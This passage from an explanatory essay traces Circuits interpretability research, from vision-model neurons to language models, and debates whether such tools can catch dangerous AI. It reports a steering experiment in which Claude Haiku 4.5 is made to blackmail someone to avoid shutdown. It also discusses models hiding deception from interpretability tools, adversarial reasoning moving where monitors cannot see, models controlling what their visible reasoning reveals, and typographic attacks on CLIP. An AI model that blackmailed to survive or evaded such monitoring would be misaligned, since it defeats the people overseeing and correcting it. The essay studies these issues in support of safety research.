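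Shah asked what equivariance would look like in language. He didn't know whether it appears in nearly all networks trained on realistic tasks or is specific to vision. If nothing similar reduces the work elsewhere, the curve detectors would be a poor guide to the effort needed for other models. Shah praised the "pretty incredible progress" of the Circuits research but noted that it was still far from the scale of large language models, which have billions of parameters. Even one billion is 20,000 times the size of the network that Olah rebuilt.

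### The Spider-Man neuron and the missing San Francisco neuron

Issue 142 also covered *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which applied the same tools to CLIP. CLIP converts images and captions into lists of numbers, and OpenAI trained it to make the lists for an image and its own caption as similar as possible. Goh and his colleague Michael Petrov noticed that one neuron responded to Spider-Man in photographs and drawings, and to the word "spider" written in an image. It also responded to other characters from the Spider-Man films and comics.

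*Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, compares neurons in the CLIP model with the "Halle Berry neuron" that neuroscientists had found in the human brain. That cell responded to photographs and sketches of the actress and to her written name. Most of the neurons the team examined in one version of CLIP were easy to interpret. Some responded to emotions, famous people or regions of the world, and one responded to "thank you" in English, French, German and Spanish.

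Some of the associations were ugly. One neuron linked the Middle East with terrorism, and another fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI suggested that interpretability could help developers find such problems before they cause harm. Finding these associations was a modest real example of the auditing Olah had proposed, on a model that nobody had altered for an auditing game. Shah found the stereotypes unsurprising and didn't discuss their value for auditing.

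The neurons didn't account for everything CLIP could do. It could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes recognise the neighbourhood, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron. The knowledge didn't seem to come from adding "California" to "city" either. OpenAI guessed that the model stored it as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form. A direction would fit the definition of a feature in "Zoom In", and the team would have missed it because they searched neuron by neuron. If the form was more complicated, the definition itself would be a problem.

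Later work at Anthropic looked for directions instead of single neurons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2025), a collection of preliminary notes, includes an experiment by Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar on how language models handle pictures made of text. Using sparse autoencoders on several Claude models, they found a feature that responded to the eyes in a face made of keyboard characters, to the circles used as eyes in drawing code, and to descriptions of eyes in several languages.

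The feature depended heavily on context. An @ sign activated it only after lines that suggested a face, and a circle in drawing code activated it only after the code had drawn the head. Position could also cause errors. When the researchers moved the curves of a dog's mouth away from its eyes in the code, a feature for mouths responded most to the dog's red collar.

Anthropic then changed features while a model was drawing. When it suppressed a feature associated with writing "smile", the model drew a frowning face, and weaker suppression gave a straight mouth. The Spider-Man neuron was therefore not a peculiarity of a model trained on photographs and captions. Changing the drawing by changing a feature is also stronger evidence than watching the feature respond. Anthropic had not yet studied how earlier parts of the model activate these features, so the result supports the claim about features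 but does not test the claim about circuits.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP's neurons respond to written words, so people can fool it with handwritten text. CLIP correctly classified a Granny Smith apple until the researchers stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it, after which it classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed these typographic attacks once the team discovered that it was using text to classify images. The team could also trace an attack to a particular neuron. For example, they got CLIP to label a dog as a piggy bank by activating a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs.

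Shah thought the phenomenon was interesting but disliked the suggestion that CLIP had made a stupid mistake. CLIP classifies an image by picking the best match from a set of possible captions. In this test, each caption named a single ImageNet category, and none described an apple with a note on it. CLIP might represent both the apple and the note and still have to choose one. Shah therefore thought there was too little evidence to say that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod.

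Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied with links to tests in which better captions greatly reduced the problem. He also pointed out that one-word categories can be ambiguous even without an attack, since a "crane" may be a bird or a machine. Shah planned to tell his readers that these tests showed CLIP did "know" it was looking at an apple with paper on it. The tests do show that CLIP retained information about the apple, but anyone who uses the model with one-word labels will still get the wrong answer.

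In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort compared written labels with a more familiar attack, which changes an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice. He tested CLIP on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. CLIP normally classified 87.37% of them correctly, and 100% when he added a handwritten label with the right answer to every picture.

Pixel changes could still fool CLIP even with the correct label in view. Adding a second copy of the label restored the right answer, another round of pixel changes overturned it, and so on. To test whether the pixel changes stopped CLIP from reading the label, Fort altered only the label in some trials and everything except the label in others, but the results gave no clear explanation. Shah suggested the puzzle as a challenge for people doing Circuits-style research. His self-described "pretty uneducated guess" was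 that it would be difficult for their methods but that they would make some progress.

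## Could a method built on image classifiers work on dangerous systems?

The Clarity team had its clearest results on image classifiers, but alignment researchers worried mainly about larger systems that could plan and perhaps deceive. The team's method might fail on larger or different models. Even if it worked on them, people might understand most of a model and still miss the part that made it dangerous.

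### Olah's list of obstacles

In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Pace suggested that Olah was optimistic because he kept making progress and saw no principled reason why it should stop. Olah thought this was fair. He wrote that the usual objection was that models with some other property would differ from vision models, and gave as examples language, very large size, a lack of visual features, recurrence (carrying information forward from one step to the next), reinforcement learning and planning.

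Olah found the objection reasonable, more so for some of these properties than others, and could imagine the work stalling. But he recalled that in 2013 nobody seemed to expect so much progress on vision models, and many people thought really understanding them was impossible. He worried that sceptics were moving the goalposts. That is a fair warning against confident pessimism, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular property is a real barrier.

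Olah noted in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, his slides for a 2020 talk at the computer-vision conference CVPR, that some reinforcement learning models trained to play Atari games seemed mostly not to learn meaningful features. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said that the researcher Jacob Hilton had found that features became easier to interpret as the training data became more diverse. The Atari models may therefore be hard to interpret because one game offers so little variety, and not because the models learned from rewards.

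### Would stronger models be easier to understand?

Hubinger's 2019 post includes a graph that Olah used to show how interpretability might change as models get stronger. The line starts high because simple models are easy to interpret. In linear regression, for example, each input has a coefficient that shows how much it affects the answer. The line then drops as models become more complicated. Olah thought these models lacked the capacity to represent the concepts they needed, so they relied on confused versions. He thought stronger models could represent the real concepts, which made them easier to interpret. He had found InceptionV1 clearer than AlexNet, an older image classifier. He expected the line to rise until models reached roughly human level, then fall again as their concepts, though still crisp, became alien to people.

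Hubinger thought that if the graph was right, interpretability should be useful up to and including AGI, though perhaps not far beyond it. That would still be valuable under continuous takeoff. He also suspected that the graph's final drop reflected only the limits of human readers, and that a person with AI assistance might still understand models past that point.

Only the start of the graph's rise was supported by data, from a comparison of two image classifiers. The peak and second fall were guesses. In 2021 Olah told 80,000 Hours that researchers would have to find out by experiment where concepts become too alien. He thought that understanding systems at or somewhat above human level would already be a big gain for safety. Beyond that, he hoped for tools that would extend thought as microscopes extend sight, by turning something people can't perceive into something they can.

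### Filan's doubts

In his review of Hubinger's post, Filan wrote that the strongest argument against interpretability research was that people might fail to understand powerful AI systems. The only answer he found in the post was the claim behind the graph, which didn't convince him. Image classifiers appeared to use concepts close to human ones, but he thought it was hard to be confident about this without knowing how the network built them. He also pointed out that feature visualization produces bizarre, unrecognizable images if the search ranges widely enough.

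Even if a model does use familiar concepts, people may be unable to find them. Filan wrote that human concepts are easy for humans to understand, but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring and chemistry. He agreed that the Circuits articles revealed something about what happens inside a network. But the team had inspected weights and neurons by hand, and he did not expect that approach to scale. He thought the public evidence could convince readers only if they deferred to the more optimistic researchers.

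The curve detectors partly answer his point about how networks build concepts, since Olah understood them well enough to write his own version. But explaining that one family of neurons took a lot of work, which supports Filan's doubts about scale.

Olah took the comparison with neuroscience seriously, because far more people study brains than circuits in artificial networks, and neuroscientists still have a long way to go. But he thought his field had large advantages. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, and they know every connection and its strength. A vision model also repeats the same neuron at every position in the image, which can leave 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons to study than in a comparable biological network.

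### Routes to larger models

By the time of the CVPR talk, the Clarity team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, covering roughly 80% of the early layers. Olah wrote in his slides that no one understood any non-trivial neural network and challenged researchers to fully understand just one.

He suggested two ways to cope with very large models. Researchers could understand circuits hierarchically, which would let them work with larger parts. He cited research on modularity by Filan and colleagues, so Filan was working on a possible answer to his own objection. Researchers could also study the differences between networks, so that they wouldn't have to start from scratch with each new model. Goh had unpublished work on this.

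In the 2021 interview, Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Those models were at least two million times larger, and even a fifty-fold saving like the one from symmetry in the curve detectors would leave a factor of at least 40,000. Shah had already raised the problem of scaling, which Olah said he was "most scared of". Olah put his confidence above 50% and admitted that he was probably "slightly delusionally optimistic".

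He hoped that stronger models would have clearer features and that more repeated patterns would turn up. Researchers might also find structures much larger than circuits, which he compared to tissues in the body. Just as a doctor treating a heart problem doesn't need to examine every cell in the foot, researchers might find the part of a model that handles social reasoning and examine only that part closely. If the stakes were high enough, he could also imagine a thousand people auditing a model. Automation was not his favourite option, partly because he liked the idea of humans understanding things, and he thought proposals for it combined too many immature ideas.

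### From vision to language

Olah had only recently started working on language models when he gave the interview, and he called himself an amateur at it. Language models contain attention heads, which move information between words and were unlike anything in the image classifiers he had studied. His team had already worked out a couple of simple circuits related to meta-learning, roughly the ability to pick up a task from examples in the text. That work had seemed "quite easy", and he saw no fundamental reason why the method should fail. He expected models that plan by exploring possible futures, such as AlphaGo, to be very different to study but not necessarily harder.

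He was right that language was not a fundamental barrier. Olah wrote in *The Next Five Hurdles* in 2024 that researchers had made very significant progress on superposition, which he would have called the most important open problem a year earlier. He might have listed scalability next. Even if people can break a very large model into understandable pieces, they still have to use those pieces to understand the whole.

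Anthropic ran into a version of this problem in May 2026. Its researchers asked a language model what colour grass is and found two active features that both seemed to represent green. When they suppressed one, the model answered "Red", but suppressing the other didn't change the answer. The second feature was connected to the codes programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed that feature, the model gave the code for blue.

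Researchers usually identify a feature by the text that activates it most and the words it makes more likely. Neither distinguished these two features, but their connections to later features did. The team then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to predict which one in each group would change the model's answer. A score of 0 was perfect, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the activating text and 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature made more likely and the later features it connected to. The groups were few and deliberately difficult, and Anthropic called the problem "far from solved". But the result supports the Circuits team's old habit of checking what later neurons do with a feature before deciding what it means.

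The same method worked in a case closer to what alignment researchers feared. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to take part in a test where it could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Anthropic found several features related to desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation. Amplifying that feature made the model commit blackmail, and amplifying the others had no effect. The researchers set up the test and knew what behaviour they were looking for, so the result doesn't show that they could find an unknown danger.

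These methods also produce far more than people can read. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about irrelevant matters such as syntax. Its researchers tried averaging a model's activity over a whole turn of conversation. An AI judge preferred these averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were less precise. The judge could use them to pick the right turn from ten in 74% of cases, compared with 95% for ordinary features. AI systems did some of the interpreting in both studies, so researchers were already using the kind of automation that Olah had been reluctant to rely on.

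### What counts as a faithful explanation?

Even if researchers could deal with a model's size, they would still need to decide when they had explained enough of it. Goh had told Dai that a translation was faithful if it kept the network's accuracy. He did not require identical outputs, which he thought were nearly impossible because of how computers round numbers. Researchers could also round the weights, or remove any that made no difference to accuracy. But he said the team had no interest in interpretable approximations.

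Dai had suggested trying this first on a toy network of about 100 neurons, but the team was already attempting it on a full vision model. A toy network might have been a poor place to start, since Olah considered visualizing very small networks one of the dead ends in his early research.

Accuracy is a sensible standard for an image classifier but too weak for a model that might be deceptive. Such a model could behave well on almost every input and badly on a few, so a readable replacement that omitted the bad behaviour might score just as well.

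### The unexplained 5%

A commenter on Hubinger's 2020 post about the article by Olah and colleagues raised a similar worry, that researchers might become very good at telling stories about what 95% of a network's weights do while missing a mesa-optimizer or deception in the remaining 5%.

One reply was that researchers could rebuild the 95% they understood as a separate, fully transparent program, then see how much worse it performed. A large drop in performance would also be evidence that the Circuits method was not providing much understanding. Another commenter hoped that researchers could learn what causes circuits to form and then train networks to be more interpretable, until they understood 99.9% and could safely discard the rest.

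Hubinger thought that something as important as deception was unlikely to end up in the unexplained part unless the model was hiding it. If so, 95% might be enough, as long as developers used their tools throughout training to steer the model away from deception before it started hiding anything. He suggested enforcing a simple condition that rules deception out, such as myopia, meaning that the model doesn't consider the later consequences of its outputs. He acknowledged that a model might learn to pass the tools' checks without becoming transparent, but thought this would be much easier to deal with than active deception.

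A commenter objected that things are already hidden in networks by default. The commenter cited "Adversarial Examples Are Features, Not Bugs", which argues that image classifiers rely on useful patterns people don't recognise, and gave the example of a recurrent network that has learned a simple set of rules. Those rules might be hard to untangle from the weights even though the network depends on them. The commenter thought the main question was whether something really big could be hidden this way.

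Olah later described how this might happen without any deception. In the 2021 interview, he said that a feature could be spread so thinly across many neurons that it would be hard to find. That possibility weakens Hubinger's argument, because developers can't steer a model away from something their tools don't detect.

### Removing the weights that don't matter

Anthropic researchers have since tried something close to the replacement test on a very small language model, with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. In the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections between its inputs, features and outputs, then removed the connections that had the least effect on its predictions.

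| Connections removed | Increase in prediction error | Approximate drop in the typical probability given to the right next token |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01 nats | 1% |
| 85% | 0.1 nats | 10% |

Some of the connections they studied were misleading. When the input is "IN" in capitals, the largest direct connection to the model's output favours "utions" as the next piece of text, even though that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model normally outweigh this connection. The researchers attribute such connections to superposition. Someone who tried to work out this model's algorithm from its largest weights, as the Circuits team had done with the car detector, could easily get it wrong.

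The model therefore needs far fewer connections than it has. But the researchers removed connections because they had little effect, not because nobody understood them. The helpful connections still outnumber the parameters of the original model, and nobody has explained them all. The measured loss is an average, so it could hide a large change in rare cases. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a simpler description of a network, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the missing 5%.

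Other researchers train language models with most of their weights set to zero, so that the circuits are simple enough to read. This makes the models less capable, and the method is still difficult to use beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) raises a version of Dai's question, since a circuit that is easy to read may not be the one the model uses.

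### Pace's prison

Pace developed his doubts about security in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a post from November 2019. He imagined prison staff who send prisoners to work in offices around the building. The staff start watching office block 17, where they reward good work and punish plotting. The prisoners do more useful work there, but anyone planning to dig a tunnel moves to block 18. In the same way, Pace argued, better transparency could make an AI system more useful while its adversarial reasoning moved somewhere the tools couldn't reach. Researchers can already see every weight in a network, but they need to understand its reasoning well enough to leave no such place. Pace, who called himself a layman, still thought the Clarity team's research seemed mostly very helpful.

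Shah replied that developers could try not to build powerful adversaries. They might, for example, align systems slightly more intelligent than people and use them to help design the next ones. A tool for detecting adversarial behaviour would need a very low failure rate, but it would not have to withstand a powerful adversary that was already working against it. Shah said his whole reply assumed continuous takeoff. Another commenter answered that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, also wanted to avoid building such adversaries but didn't think it would be easy. Yudkowsky wanted an approach that would still work if developers accidentally built something much more powerful than they intended.

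Hubinger's plan to train models away from deception and Shah's reply both assume that interpretability tools will be good enough before a model has any reason to deceive. If they aren't, training against the tools could teach the model to hide its deception where they can't detect it.

### Partial success and visible reasoning

Olah thought interpretability could be worthwhile without succeeding completely. He told 80,000 Hours that even if researchers could not understand a whole model, they might understand its social reasoning well enough to tell whether it was being manipulative. If that was also too difficult, they might still catch some problems some of the time. He also thought examples of unsafe behaviour in weaker systems could help people agree to act before stronger ones arrived, because it was very hard to coordinate around an abstract danger.

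Researchers have achieved some of these more modest goals, for example in the auditing games and the blackmail experiment. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review of the field that grew out of work like Circuits, concludes that researchers must solve many problems before the field can provide many of its scientific and practical benefits.

For now, people who oversee AI agents often use another AI model to read the agent's actions and written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI tests advanced models before release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly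 solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. A reliable way to read a model's internals would make this much less worrying, but AISI found that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.
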